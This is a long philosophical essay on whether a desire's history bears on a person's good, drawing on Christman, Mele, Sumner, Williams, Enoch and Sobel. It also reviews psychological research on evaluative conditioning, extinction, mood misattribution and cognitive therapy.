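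According to Hawkins, Christman's later work focuses on how people regard a trait given its history, which allows the pianist to keep his music. Christman also speaks more of feeling alienated from a trait than of resisting it. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes his fullest statement, from *The Politics of Persons* (2009). People must be competent to form effective intentions based on the trait and able to reflect on it critically. We then imagine them reflecting on it at length, in varied conditions and in light of how it arose, with nothing distorting their reflection. The trait is authentic unless they would feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of their lives.

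Quante objects that Christman leaves it unclear how much alienation is too much. The test is too lenient if it counts only alienation so deep that people lose any settled sense of themselves, but if it counts any reservation, it demands more wholeheartedness than most people have. If Owen laughs at his own vanity while he checks who has cited him, for example, it is hard to say whether he is alienated from it.

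The revision also has the adult decide instead of the child. This makes it easier for the obedient wife's desire to pass the test, since she would judge her life story by the values she learned at school. The requirement to reflect in a variety of conditions might help, if one of them were a year among the neighbours. But Christman would have to explain why that year would improve her judgement rather than just influence it in another direction.

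### Mele on bypassing control

Alfred Mele's condition for autonomy doesn't depend on the person's approval. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he argues roughly that people do not hold a value autonomously if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental lives and they now can't get rid of it. These capacities include assessing a new value in light of the values one already has, and encouraging or resisting its growth. Mele makes an exception for people who arranged the bypassing themselves.

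A drug that made someone love obedience overnight would clearly bypass these capacities. The school is a less clear case because most schools mix two methods. A teacher engages a girl's judgement by giving her arguments for obedience and letting her object, but not by drilling her in it before she can assess it.

According to *Beyond History*, Mele holds that full autonomy depends not only on how people's attitudes originated but also on how people continue to possess them and how the attitudes influence what they do. Someone might take up gambling after careful thought and later be unable to stop. Nothing was wrong with how the desire began, but the gambler may no longer control it.

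### Sumner on informed and autonomous satisfaction

Christman and Mele were writing mainly about autonomy. L. W. Sumner brings autonomy into a theory of well-being in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). According to Petersen's *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (2008), Sumner thinks that welfare consists in authentic happiness, which requires people to be satisfied with their lives and their satisfaction to be informed and autonomous.

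The information requirement deals with cases like that of a businessman who is happy because he doesn't know that his wife is unfaithful and his partner is stealing from the firm. His happiness doesn't count if he would withdraw his favourable judgement of his life if he learned the truth. But he might say that his life was great anyway, and Sumner leaves that decision to him.

Sumner adds the autonomy requirement to deal with cases such as the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, which he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. These people may have all the facts, but he suspects that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered the standards by which they judge their lives. He writes that they have "never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". As Petersen restates the requirement, a person's experiences in the parts of life that matter to them must not result from things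 like coercion, indoctrination or exploitation.

Sumner is concerned with satisfaction rather than desire, but an idealized-preference theory could borrow the requirement and count only desires that are both informed and autonomous. Petersen's rule would then exclude the wife's desire to obey. But Sumner does not commit to a particular theory of autonomy, and Hawkins reports that Sumner finds Christman's approach the most promising. If Sumner adopted it, the wife's contentment could still count, because she might never have resisted her schooling.

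### Williams on beliefs and power

In *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams considers how disadvantaged people come to believe that their society is just. He asks whether they would give up the belief "if they were to understand properly how they came to hold" it. Learning something under compulsion isn't enough to discredit it. Many people learned arithmetic unwillingly, and they don't abandon it when they remember this.

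Williams saw that the result depends on what else these people believe when they apply the test. If they keep all their present beliefs, almost anything will pass. If they judge from a completely external point of view, the test adds nothing distinctive. So he describes a line of reasoning that starts from what they believe now:

1. They believe that the system is basically just.
2. They realise that they believe this only because more powerful people trained them to.
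3. They see that these instructors have the authority to call the system just only if it is just.
4. They find good explanations of why the instructors would believe in their own authority, and teach accordingly, even if the system were unjust.

At this point they have no reason left to take the instructors' word for it. Arithmetic is different because there is no obvious reason to teach it unless it is likely to be true, and the lessons suggest ways to check it.

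This reasoning might apply to the obedient wife, since she could begin by trusting her teachers and end up questioning their authority. Something similar happens in Deepa Mehta's film *Water* (2005), which Hawkins discusses. Shakuntala, a Hindu widow in the 1930s, lives in an ascetic home for widows. A young man tells her that families invented the rules for widows to avoid the expense of supporting them. She is shocked, but by the end of the film she asks him to help a seven-year-old widow escape.

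Williams's test is less useful for desires that don't depend on anyone's teaching. Owen could stop trusting the people who told him that eminence is admirable, and so stop believing it, but still crave eminence.

Mele's condition and Petersen's version of Sumner's requirement are pure history tests, because whether someone bypassed your control or indoctrinated you doesn't depend on what you think of it. Christman and Williams mainly apply endorsement tests to history, by asking what people would think of the process if they understood it. In 1991 Christman relied on the earlier self's judgment, while his later conditions and Williams's test rely on people's judgment looking back. Christman also judges the process directly when he excludes influences that inhibit reflection. Williams imagines people rejecting a belief because they see that they have no good reason to hold it, not because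 repetition has worn it away, so his test isn't a survival test, though his phrase "give it up" may suggest one.

### A child's first desires

Nobody accepted or resisted their first desires, because a baby wants warmth and company long before it can think about wanting them. If a desire counts only when an earlier self has accepted it, and that self's standards must have passed the same test, the test eventually requires approval from an infant who couldn't have given it. So either no desires count, or some count without passing the test.

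Christman's hypothetical question doesn't clearly avoid this. We could ask whether the baby would have resisted if it had been able to reflect. But a baby who could reflect on its upbringing would be a very different creature, and we would have to decide what values to give it. As Hawkins says of older children, nobody judges an influence from an "evaluative vacuum".

A better reply is to make the requirement negative. In a later paper on moral responsibility, Mele distinguishes between requiring agents to have a certain kind of history and requiring them to lack one. He imagines agents who have just come into existence, fully formed, and have never done anything. They can't have a suitable past, but they can meet a requirement not to have a bad one. Similarly, a baby's desire for warmth can count because nobody bypassed the baby's capacity for control, and this stops the regress.

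But the earlier the teaching starts, the less a bypassing test can detect, because nobody can bypass capacities that a child does not yet have. The obedient wife's teachers started early. A defender could add that a process also fails if it prevents a child from developing the capacity to question what she is taught. That would distinguish the school from a parent who teaches a toddler to share. But it might also condemn everything the girl learned at the school, including reading, unless we could say which lessons she would have rejected if she had been free to question them. Working that out would take us back to Christman's hypothetical question.

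### Identical minds with different pasts

In Mele's best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because of values she developed herself. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean has brainwashers give Beth the same values as Ann, without Beth's knowledge. Beth now resembles Ann in every respect that affects how she works.

If the two women are now exactly alike in mind, they will respond in the same way to the same facts, so survival and endorsement tests must treat their desires alike. A history test can count Ann's desire to work and disregard Beth's. The objection is that this makes a person's good depend on something that has left no difference between the two women. Both would be delighted to finish a book and miserable if someone stopped them, so it is hard to see how finishing it could be good for only one of them.

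A defender can reply that the past often matters even when it leaves no trace. The dean wronged Beth, and she may not be to blame if she now neglects her friends. But those claims are about how he treated her and what she is responsible for, and the work could still be good for her now. If nobody could restore her old values, keeping her from the work she loves would hardly be kind. The example therefore supports a history test of autonomy better than a history test of a person's good.

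Hawkins raises a similar difficulty with the case of the obedient wife. She retells the story with parents who use no oppressive methods. They value female subservience, and their daughter trusts them and comes to value it too. Both this woman and the original wife have the same values, and both are hungry and lonely. A history test that objected only to oppressive methods would disregard the original wife's desire to obey but count the second woman's. Yet if the life is bad for one of them because of what it is like to live it, it is bad for both. So some of our unease about the original case must come from the wife's hunger rather than her schooling.

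Hawkins's other example involves no indoctrination either. She adapts Quoyle, the hero of Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, into a shy, awkward man who is by temperament unusually sensitive to rejection. His parents admire good-looking go-getters. He adopts their standards to win approval, fails to meet them, and comes to feel worthless. He could then end up, like Quoyle in the novel, adoring a wife who steals from him and openly takes lovers. His attitudes would probably pass a history test. Defenders of the test can accept this, since they need not claim that every desire with an acceptable history is wise. But they will need another explanation for why this marriage is bad for him.

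### Who sets the standard

A history test needs a standard for good processes, and it is hard to derive one from the person's own idealized preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* reports wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but no consensus about what makes an influence a threat. Rational persuasion can't be the standard for everything. Williams calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction", and he doubts we can separate rational from irrational ways of exercising persuasive power.

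If the person sets the standard, it may be one that her indoctrinators taught her, but if the theorist sets it, the theory no longer defers entirely to the person. Christman wants to avoid what he calls perfectionism. A review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains this as the view that the validity of some values doesn't depend on a person's own judgement. It would be perfectionist, for example, to say that nobody can autonomously follow a military code that demands unconditional obedience. Christman can therefore fault the girl's school for how it taught obedience, but not for teaching it.

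One reply is that a standard for methods is more modest than a standard for ends. We can object to teachers who punish questions even if we haven't decided whether wives should obey their husbands. Brandt and Railton also set standards when they require information and good reasoning. Hawkins notes that these are values too, though almost everyone accepts that they improve judgement. Many people would say the same about being free to ask questions. But the obedient wife may disagree, and a theorist who disregards her desire on this ground overrules her even when she is fully informed.

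A standard can also be too demanding. In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan reconstructs Williams's view of when the history of an outlook vindicates it: only if people who held any rival outlook had reason to see the change to the present one as an improvement. Liberal ideas of equal rights fail this condition, because defenders of the old monarchies had no such reason. A history test that required this kind of vindication would therefore exclude a commitment to equality along with the wife's commitment to obedience.

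## Why knowing the cause of a desire should count against it

Learning the cause of a belief can give someone good reason to stop trusting it. Suppose Owen believes that a rival faked her data. He then finds out that a bored colleague once drew a name from a hat and spread the story about whoever it was, to see how fast gossip travels. Owen should now doubt his belief, for the following reasons:

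1. He believes that his rival faked her data because of the rumour.
2. The rumour would have reached and convinced him whether or not she had faked anything.
3. He has no other evidence that she did.
4. So he has no reason to trust the belief, and should suspend judgement.

The trouble with the rumour is that it would have been the same whether or not the rival was a fraud. This doesn't show that she is honest, since the colleague may by chance have drawn the name of a real fraud. Nor does the belief's having a cause count against it. If Owen had formed it by reading her lab notebooks, knowing this would not trouble him, because he wouldn't have believed it if the notebooks had been in order.

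The same argument about Owen's desire for high standing would begin with the claim that he wants it because it won his ancestors mates. The next step would be to claim that selection would have given him this desire whether or not something else was the case. It is hard to say what that something else is, because a desire isn't true or false. The obvious candidate is that high standing was worth having, but that makes sense only if something other than Owen's wanting it settles whether it is worth having.

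### If desires are impressions of value

Some philosophers think that wanting something is a way of seeing it as good, or even of believing there is reason to pursue it. On such a view, Owen's craving includes an impression that high standing is worth having, and the argument succeeds. Selection would have given him this impression even if standing were worthless, as long as men who sought it left more children. Unless he has other grounds for thinking standing worthwhile, he shouldn't rely on the impression.

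Owen might have the craving anyway. A straight stick in a glass of water still looks bent to someone who understands refraction. If a craving is like that, the ancestral story could discredit it completely without weakening it, and Brandt's survival test would give the wrong result. If a desire is more like a belief, and Owen is rational, his craving should fade as his suspicion of his rival did.

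The argument threatens parental love too, since selection would presumably have produced it whether or not children's welfare mattered. Parents would need a reason other than this evolved affection for thinking that their children's welfare matters, such as that any child's pain is bad. Owen would need a similar reason for thinking that prizes matter.

This view of desire is also a problem for idealized-preference theories. If desires are impressions of value, they are evidence of what is good for people but don't make it good, just as a doctor's diagnosis is evidence of an illness but doesn't make the patient ill. The informed Owen may be an excellent judge of whether eminence is good for the ordinary Owen, but his desire wouldn't make it good.

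### If nothing is valuable before someone wants it

Hume called desires "original existences". As Hubin explains, Hume thought desires don't represent anything, so they can conflict with reason only through the beliefs that accompany them. A desire to wear a garlic necklace is irrational if it depends on an irrational belief in vampires, but someone who just likes garlic necklaces makes no such mistake.

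Suppose whatever Owen wants is good for him because he wants it. Then selection could not have given him the wrong desire. It made eminence good for him by making him want it, and if it had made him want obscurity instead, obscurity would have been good for him. The argument about beliefs works only if the process that forms them can produce mistaken ones, and on this theory no process can produce mistaken intrinsic desires.

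The claim that learning a desire's cause need not reveal a mistake in it is easiest to accept for simple tastes. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, assumes that people's reasons to seek particular flavours, smells and colours depend on whether they like them. If a woman learns that she likes liquorice because her grandfather always had some in his coat, she hasn't found a mistake in her liking. The desire for eminence is less simple, and Sobel accepts that it is more controversial to treat other values as depending on our attitudes in this way.

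Idealized-preference theories allow a person's actual desires to be mistaken, because they go by what he would want if he were informed. Natural selection might have given Owen his craving for eminence whether or not his informed self would want it for him, so the craving's origin might make the ordinary Owen suspect that his informed self would disagree. But the informed Owen isn't trying to guess what he would want, so he needs another reason to count the craving's evolutionary origin against it.

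Hubin thinks Hume's argument still allows us to criticise some things that are neither true nor false. His example is a gambler who wants only to win as much as possible and knows that the outcomes are independent of one another. If he bets as though they weren't, he acts irrationally, although he has no false beliefs. His betting fails to meet a standard set by his own aim. To criticise Owen's craving, we also need a standard that it fails to meet.

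### Three ways to make origins matter

A preference-based theory can make a desire's origin matter by appealing to a hidden false belief, a second-order desire, or a standard for the process that formed the original desire.

The least controversial explanation is that knowing a desire's cause can reveal a hidden false belief. Suppose Owen longs to join an academy because a brochure persuaded him that its members work together on hard problems, when they only meet once a year for lunch. Remembering the brochure may help him find the mistake. But if the brochure had been accurate, it would have caused the same desire and he would have had nothing to correct. On this explanation, a desire's history is useful only for finding errors, so it doesn't count against a badly caused desire that involves none.

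A theory that says wanting makes things good can't extend it to the ancestral story by saying that Owen believes he wants standing because standing is worth having, and that the story shows this belief is false. That argument assumes standing is worth having, or not, before he wants it, which the theory denies.

Under Railton's theory and CEV, the ancestral story can count directly through a second-order desire about origins, but only for people who have such a desire. It is also unclear why that desire should take priority. Sobel cites Michael Smith's argument that theories in Hume's tradition have no reason to prefer second-order desires to whichever desire is stronger. Owen's craving may be much stronger than his dislike of its origin. The dislike is also only a desire, though a theorist might say that it better reflects who he really is.

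A theory that sets a standard for how desires are formed, as the history tests do, can exclude a desire whatever the person who has it thinks, but it then no longer defers entirely to that person. If nothing is good for people until they want it, the theorist also cannot defend the standard by saying that good processes lead people to want what is really good.

### Enoch's watch

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argues that even the requirement of full information is hard to justify. His target is any theory on which an idealized response, such as an informed desire, makes something valuable rather than merely detecting its value. In Sobel's summary, the argument begins with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on what your watch shows. But if whatever your watch showed were the right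 time because your watch showed it, cleaning it could not make it more accurate. Similarly, Enoch thinks, it makes sense to improve people's desires if they detect value that is already there, but not if they make things valuable, because then there is nothing for them to get wrong.

One reply is that without idealization nobody could be mistaken about value. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, makes this point about a simple form of moral relativism. If disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for you, your moral views are infallible and you have no reason to reflect on them. Idealization makes error possible again, but so would a rule nobody would accept, such as ignoring every desire people acquired on a Tuesday.

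Enoch accepts, for the sake of argument, that idealized theories give the right results about what is good for people. But he thinks a theory needs something else in its favour, because many different theories could give the same results. Egonsson (2006) raises a related practical question by asking what the point is of leaving someone's actual preference unsatisfied because she would not have it in a situation she isn't in. If Owen will never think about his ancestors, it isn't obvious why how he would react to them should decide whether anyone helps him win a prize.

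David Lewis suggested that idealization reflects what people already do. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires more afterwards. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that the value exists whether or not they desire it. He allows that a theorist could keep the practice without the assumption. As Sobel points out, Brandt and Railton offered their theories as revisions of this kind, so Enoch's challenge is much weaker against them than it first appears.

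A revised theory still has to specify which parts of the practice to keep. Many people would discount a desire if they learned that a hypnotist had given it to them, but few would discount their love for a child on learning that it had evolved. So ordinary practice supports paying attention to some origins, but theorists have to work out what distinguishes those origins from the rest.

### How far Sobel's reply covers causes

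To support his reply that informed people want the thing as it really is, Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream you like best. You might clean your palate between flavours, taste each one when you are equally hungry, and vary the order in case toothpaste affects the first taste. The test could even be double-blind, so that nobody could steer it towards the answer they wanted. These precautions give you a better idea of what eating each flavour would be like. You can be right or wrong about that, even if which flavour is best for you depends only on which one you like.

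He also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get results they had already decided on. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. If that is true, full-information theories would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted to guarantee a particular result.

Cleaning your palate corrects for the toothpaste, which affects how the ice cream tastes now but not how a bowl of it will taste next week. Sobel's reply therefore supports discounting a desire if its cause makes the thing desired seem better or worse than it would be. If Owen is especially keen on a prize this week because someone has just snubbed him, the snub is like the toothpaste. His inherited drive is different because he will still have it on the night he wins the prize, and it will affect how winning feels, so an accurate forecast has to take it into account.

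A desire's origin can also be a fact about one of the options someone is choosing between, as when Owen is deciding whether to keep his craving or try to get rid of it. Sobel's reply gives him a reason to consider where the craving came from, though he may not care about it.

Enoch also claims that only people's actual desires can connect them to their good without alienating them from it. Sobel answers that people don't feel alienated from something good just because they didn't know they would like it. People ask locals which restaurants are good, and parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. By the same reasoning, a friend who tells Owen that he would enjoy teaching gives him useful advice about what suits him. Telling him about his ancestors would do this only if it helped to predict what he would enjoy.

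Sobel mentions a second reason to idealize, which applies more easily to knowledge of a desire's causes. Desires can't be true or false, but someone might say that desires formed with knowledge of all the facts are less arbitrary, because reason has influenced them as much as it can. On this view, the ancestral story matters simply because it is true. But Sobel doubts that idealizing theorists had this in mind. Williams asked only that people avoid false beliefs, and Lewis only that they imagine their options accurately, presumably because they don't need to know every truth to understand what an option would be like.

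Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked that it can play very different roles. Sobel's two reasons illustrate this. Someone who wants an accurate picture of winning a prize can usually ignore the ancestral story, but someone who wants desires that reflect as many facts as possible has to consider it.

### Facts that change a desire without correcting it

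The second reason assumes that when learning a fact changes a desire, the change is rational. Allan Gibbard objects that vivid information can change a desire without showing that there was anything wrong with it. Suppose a woman enjoys kissing her husband until a microbiologist friend describes, with photographs, the bacteria they exchange. For the next month, she doesn't want to kiss him. What her friend said was true, and she already knew about the bacteria in general terms, but the photographs don't show that she was wrong to enjoy kissing him.

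Vivid information can also strengthen a desire. A man who gave up smoking years ago might want a cigarette badly after remembering exactly how the first one of the day used to taste. It would be odd to conclude that he had been wrong not to want one. In both cases the facts change what people want, but we can't infer from the change which desires they ought to have.

Loeb traces the problem to the causal approach of full-information theories, which ask what desires information would cause people to have. He argues that because information can change a desire without improving it, this approach can't do justice to what he calls the epistemic intuition, that people's desires improve when they are informed.

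When a belief changes, we can ask whether the evidence supports the change. If two jurors hear the same evidence and only one becomes convinced of the defendant's guilt, we can ask which of them judged it better. Sennett complains that Brandt never considers whether other people's reactions to the same facts are evidence of how a person should react. If Owen and a colleague with the same ambition both learn the ancestral story and only Owen loses the ambition, then by Brandt's test his was irrational and hers wasn't, even if neither of them misjudged anything.

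Brandt could reply that this is all he means by "irrational", but that doesn't explain why failing to survive should count against a desire. To explain that, we need to know why the story changed Owen's mind. It might have corrected a false belief about eminence, or he might have wanted all along not to have ambitions of this kind. If neither is true, and he simply finds the thought of his ancestors off-putting, the story affected him the way the photographs affected the woman.

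### When a desire acquires better grounds

A desire's bad origin can also stop mattering, as in Shope's parallel with prejudiced beliefs that evidence later supports. Suppose a landlord assumes out of prejudice that his new tenant will damage the flat, and later finds holes in the wall. He now has evidence, so the origin of his belief is no longer a reason to suspend judgement. But he also has to base the belief on that evidence. If he would still blame the tenant after learning that a plumber had made the holes, he is still relying on his prejudice.

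A desire can change in a similar way. Suppose Owen took up the cello at fourteen to outshine a cousin. The cousin gave up music long ago, and Owen now plays alone because he loves it. If desires are impressions of value, he has had many years to form better impressions of playing. If nothing is valuable before someone wants it, he still knows what playing is like, so by Sobel's standard he wants it as it really is, even though there was no earlier value for him to discover. On either view, remembering the cousin gives him no reason to stop.

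The two views therefore agree that what keeps a desire going matters more than what started it. Hubin distinguishes basic from derivative desires in the same way, by how a desire now relates to a person's other beliefs and desires rather than by whether another desire first caused it. A history test based only on how Owen took up the cello would exclude a desire that has nothing wrong with it now. A better test would depend on whether the rivalry still explains why he plays.

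It is harder to tell whether Owen's craving for standing has acquired better grounds. He may say that standing brings in money for his laboratory. That is a good reason to seek it as a means, but it doesn't show that his intrinsic desire for it has changed. If the laboratory received a permanent endowment and he were still just as anxious to win prizes, that would show that the money was not what sustained the craving.

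Or he may say that after twenty years he knows what eminence is like, and enjoys it. This is a better answer, and he could say much the same about the cello. But the rivalry with his cousin no longer plays any part in his enjoyment of music, whereas his inherited drive may be why he enjoys applause. If so, the drive that made him want eminence also produces the experience he now gives as his reason for wanting it. Someone who thinks desires are impressions of value could object that he has no independent evidence that eminence is worthwhile, though he needs no such evidence if, as others could reply, nothing is valuable before a person wants it.

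## Evidence on whether learning a desire's cause weakens it

Brandt's survival test depends on the prediction that ill-founded desires will fade if people vividly and repeatedly go over the facts about them, including how they came to have them. To test this directly, researchers would recruit chemists as ambitious as Owen, teach half of them where their ambition came from, have them rehearse the story for months, and check whether they cared less about prizes than the other half. Psychologists have instead studied parts of the process. They have given people new likings and tried to remove them, told people what was causing their moods, and compared versions of psychotherapy with and without the examination of thoughts.

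### Likings learned in the laboratory

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much people like something after it has appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. A researcher might show people an unfamiliar face next to pictures of puppies and later ask how much they like the face. Brandt thought people acquire many of their desires in much the same way, though liking a face is very different from wanting something, such as a prize.

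Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58), which is moderate by the usual conventions. Results varied a great deal, and chance explained only about 30 per cent of the variation. The effect was larger when people reported their own likings than when researchers inferred them, for instance from reaction times.

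Hofmann and colleagues found that the effect was stronger in people who noticed the pairings. We might expect the opposite if knowing where a liking came from tended to weaken it. Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences*, controlled awareness by varying how long people saw each image. In two experiments, people came to like or dislike images they saw for a full second, but not images shown so briefly that they were unlikely to notice them. A preregistered replication of a well-known experiment on unaware conditioning, with 1,478 adults, found a small effect under the original criterion for who counted as unaware, but no effect under three other criteria.

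So a person can know about a pairing and still be influenced by it. But someone who notices that a face came with puppies may not realise that the puppies are why she likes it. If she does, she may or may not be able to resist the effect. *Evaluative Conditioning*, a 2023 review, lists people's control over the effect once they have noticed the pairing among the field's most important open questions. Owen may remember every dinner at which his parents looked up because he had won something at school. The experiments give no reason to think that remembering those dinners would weaken his craving, but they don't test whether also seeing them as its cause would.

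Researchers have had some success changing conditioned likings with a different kind of information, the kind that changes how people feel about whatever originally produced the liking. Suppose Owen wants prizes because they used to come with his father's approval, and he then learns that his father was a swindler whose approval was worth little. He might now want prizes less, but because his opinion of his father has changed. A man who learned that his desire had the same origin but still admired his father might want prizes as much as ever.

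### When the pairing stops

Brandt relied on extinction, the fading of a learned response to something once it is no longer paired with something pleasant. Levey and Martin proposed in the 1980s that likings are an exception and persist after the pairing stops, and Baeyens (1988) took up this proposal. *Resistance to extinction of human evaluative conditioning using a between-subjects design* supports it with two experiments in which people saw the conditioned things alone many times and liked them just as much afterwards. However, Hofmann and colleagues found that conditioning effects were on average smaller after extinction than before.

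Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer (2015), in *Is evaluative conditioning really resistant to extinction*, offer an explanation of the conflict. In three experiments with 784 participants, extinction (showing things without what they had been paired with) reduced how much people said they liked them, but only if people had already rated them once after the pairing. Liking didn't change on a priming measure, which infers it from how people respond to something else immediately afterwards. They conclude that extinction changed how people arrived at a rating but not the underlying liking.

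*Testing the judgment-related account for the extinction of evaluative conditioning* (2020) describes two larger experiments, with 2,181 participants in total. They used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort things together with pleasant or unpleasant words, and again found no sign of extinction on this indirect measure. But reported likings weakened if people had earlier rated anything, even things that had played no part in the conditioning. The researchers say they don't yet know exactly what makes a reported liking change.

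The wording of the question also matters. After extinction, people typically stop expecting the pleasant thing to appear but still like whatever used to come with it. According to *A Memory-Based Judgment Account of Expectancy-Liking Dissociations in Evaluative Conditioning* (2019), this happens because people judge how much they like something from their whole experience, but judge what to expect next from recent experience only. The difference disappeared when the researchers had people judge their liking at that moment, and reversed when they also asked for expectations based on the whole history.

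A survival test would have to choose between these questions. After months of reviewing the facts, Owen might say that he feels indifferent to eminence today, but that overall it is one of the things he loves. Whether his craving has survived depends on which answer counts, or on whether we disregard both and judge by what he does when a prize committee calls.

Brandt also relied on counterconditioning, in which the desired thing is paired with something unpleasant instead of something pleasant. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis, covers attempts to use pairing to change attitudes and behaviour that people already had, which is closer to Owen's situation than teaching someone to like a new face. Across 505 effects from 23,845 participants, the average effect was 0.21 standard deviations. The effect was smaller when researchers waited before measuring it, and there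 was some evidence that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower. Since pairing with real pictures and sounds shifts existing attitudes so little, it is hard to be confident that Owen could change his by thinking about committee meetings.

### Responses that come back

Mark Bouton and other psychologists who study extinction have found that a response that has disappeared can return after a delay, after a reminder of whatever originally reinforced it, or when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened. The usual interpretation is that the animal still remembers what it first learned, but has also learned something new that competes with it and is partly tied to the place where extinction happened.

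First impressions of people can also return after later information has changed them. In a typical experiment, participants learn something good about a stranger in one setting, then something bad about him in another. A meta-analysis found that the first impression partly returned when participants went back to the first setting, with an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations over 30 studies and 3,142 people. In a new setting, the effect was 0.17, over 27 studies and 2,930 people. Both effects are small, but selective publication is unlikely to have produced them, because the researchers included all their groups' unpublished studies.

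Suppose Owen spends a winter in his study going over the facts about his ambition, until the thought of a prize no longer excites him. In spring he sees a rival signing books in a conference hall, and the craving returns at full strength. Vivid knowledge extinguished the craving in the study, and it might do so in the hall if he went over the facts again there. Brandt says that people should go over the facts at a suitable time, but this example suggests there may be no single time or place at which the result is definitive.

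### Blaming the room or the weather

In attribution experiments, researchers tell people about a feeling's cause, rather than removing a liking's cause as in extinction experiments. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published the two best-known attribution experiments in 1983 in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*.

The first experiment put 61 undergraduates in a small, unpleasant room, which Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* as dark and soundproofed. They told some students that people tended to feel tense and depressed in the room, told others that people tended to feel elated, and told the rest nothing. The students then described a happy or a sad event from their own lives in detail and rated their satisfaction with life as a whole. Describing a sad event lowered the ratings, except among students who had been told that the room tended to make people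 tense and depressed, and so could blame their mood on it. Describing a happy event raised the ratings whatever the students had heard about the room.

In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked, as an aside, about the weather. Schwarz and Clore inferred that people use their current feelings as information about their lives, and stop doing so when they see that the feelings come from somewhere else.

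These experiments support the view that knowledge of causes makes a difference less than they seem to. The students' judgements depended on what they believed about the cause of their sadness, and in the first experiment that belief was false. Their sadness came from the memory they had just written about, but they had been misled into blaming the room. If a false explanation can change people's judgements this much, a change of judgement is poor evidence that someone has learned the true cause.

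Schwarz and Clore also measured judgements about life, and a judgement can change while the feeling remains. A student who blames the room for their sadness may still be just as sad. If Owen reacted this way, he would stop treating his craving as a sign that eminence was worth having, but he would still crave it, which is all that matters for a survival test.

Moods may also be unusually easy to discount. Schwarz and Clore point out that people are often in a bad mood without thinking about its source, but are angry about something in particular, which makes them less likely to mistake their anger for a reaction to something else. Owen's ambition is more like anger. He knows that it is directed at prizes, and the ancestral story doesn't suggest that he has confused them with something else.

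### Larger tests of the mood effect

Each of the 1983 experiments divided its participants among six conditions, leaving only about 10 people per condition in the first and 14 in the second. The difference between sunny and rainy days was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) compares this with the gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse, which is only about 1.5 points, so the effect of rain is hard to believe.

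Simonsohn cites an Australian survey with 90,000 observations as showing that the weather had basically no effect on life satisfaction. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), who analysed the survey in *Subjective wellbeing*, report robust evidence that day-to-day weather does affect life satisfaction. Both descriptions could be fair, because a sample that large can reveal an effect too small to matter. An American study of a million people found no effect even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

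Schwarz objected that the original study was about people misattributing their moods, and that the large surveys didn't measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory may be right even if the weather finding is wrong. Other researchers have since tested the influence of mood itself, in nine replications with 118 to 401 participants each. Most found no significant effect on life satisfaction or happiness, and the significant effects were much smaller than the earlier ones. If moods hardly influence how people judge their lives, then pointing out a mood's cause can't reduce that influence by much.

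One later experiment did find that pointing out a cause had an effect. In May 2020, O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues telephoned 200 kidney transplant patients who were isolating at home because of COVID-19. They asked a randomly chosen 114 of them how the pandemic was making them feel, then asked everyone the four questions from the weather study. Patients asked about the pandemic rated their satisfaction with life 1.01 points higher out of ten than the others did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.50 to 1.52), and their desire to change their lives 1.35 points lower.

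That last result is especially relevant because it concerns a desire. Perhaps the patients had taken their low spirits as a sign that their lives needed changing, and wanted change less once they thought of the pandemic. However, they also reported feeling happier at that moment, by 0.64 points. If the question had only led them to discount a bad mood, their mood needn't have improved. A simpler explanation is that, after seven weeks of isolation, they enjoyed being asked how they felt. The study also had no comparison group in good spirits, and no follow-up to see whether the change lasted until the next day.

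### Taking cognitive therapy apart

Psychotherapy lasts longer than a telephone call and deals with things that matter to people. In Aaron Beck's cognitive therapy, patients learn to notice the thoughts that accompany their distress, trace them to more basic beliefs about themselves, and test them against the evidence. Therapists also encourage patients to change what they do, for example by scheduling activities they might enjoy. Brandt would want to know how much of the therapy's effect comes from examining thoughts and beliefs rather than from changing behavior.

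In 1996, the psychologist Neil Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments. One group worked only on becoming more active. A second group also learned to challenge their passing negative thoughts. The third received Beck's full therapy, which includes work on basic beliefs. The full therapy did no better than either of the partial versions, at the end of treatment or six months later. Patients who had worked only on becoming more active also changed their negative thinking as much as the others did.

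With about 50 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't test whether confronting thoughts would help on its own, since every group worked on activity. But it counts against the idea that people must examine the beliefs behind their distress to feel better.

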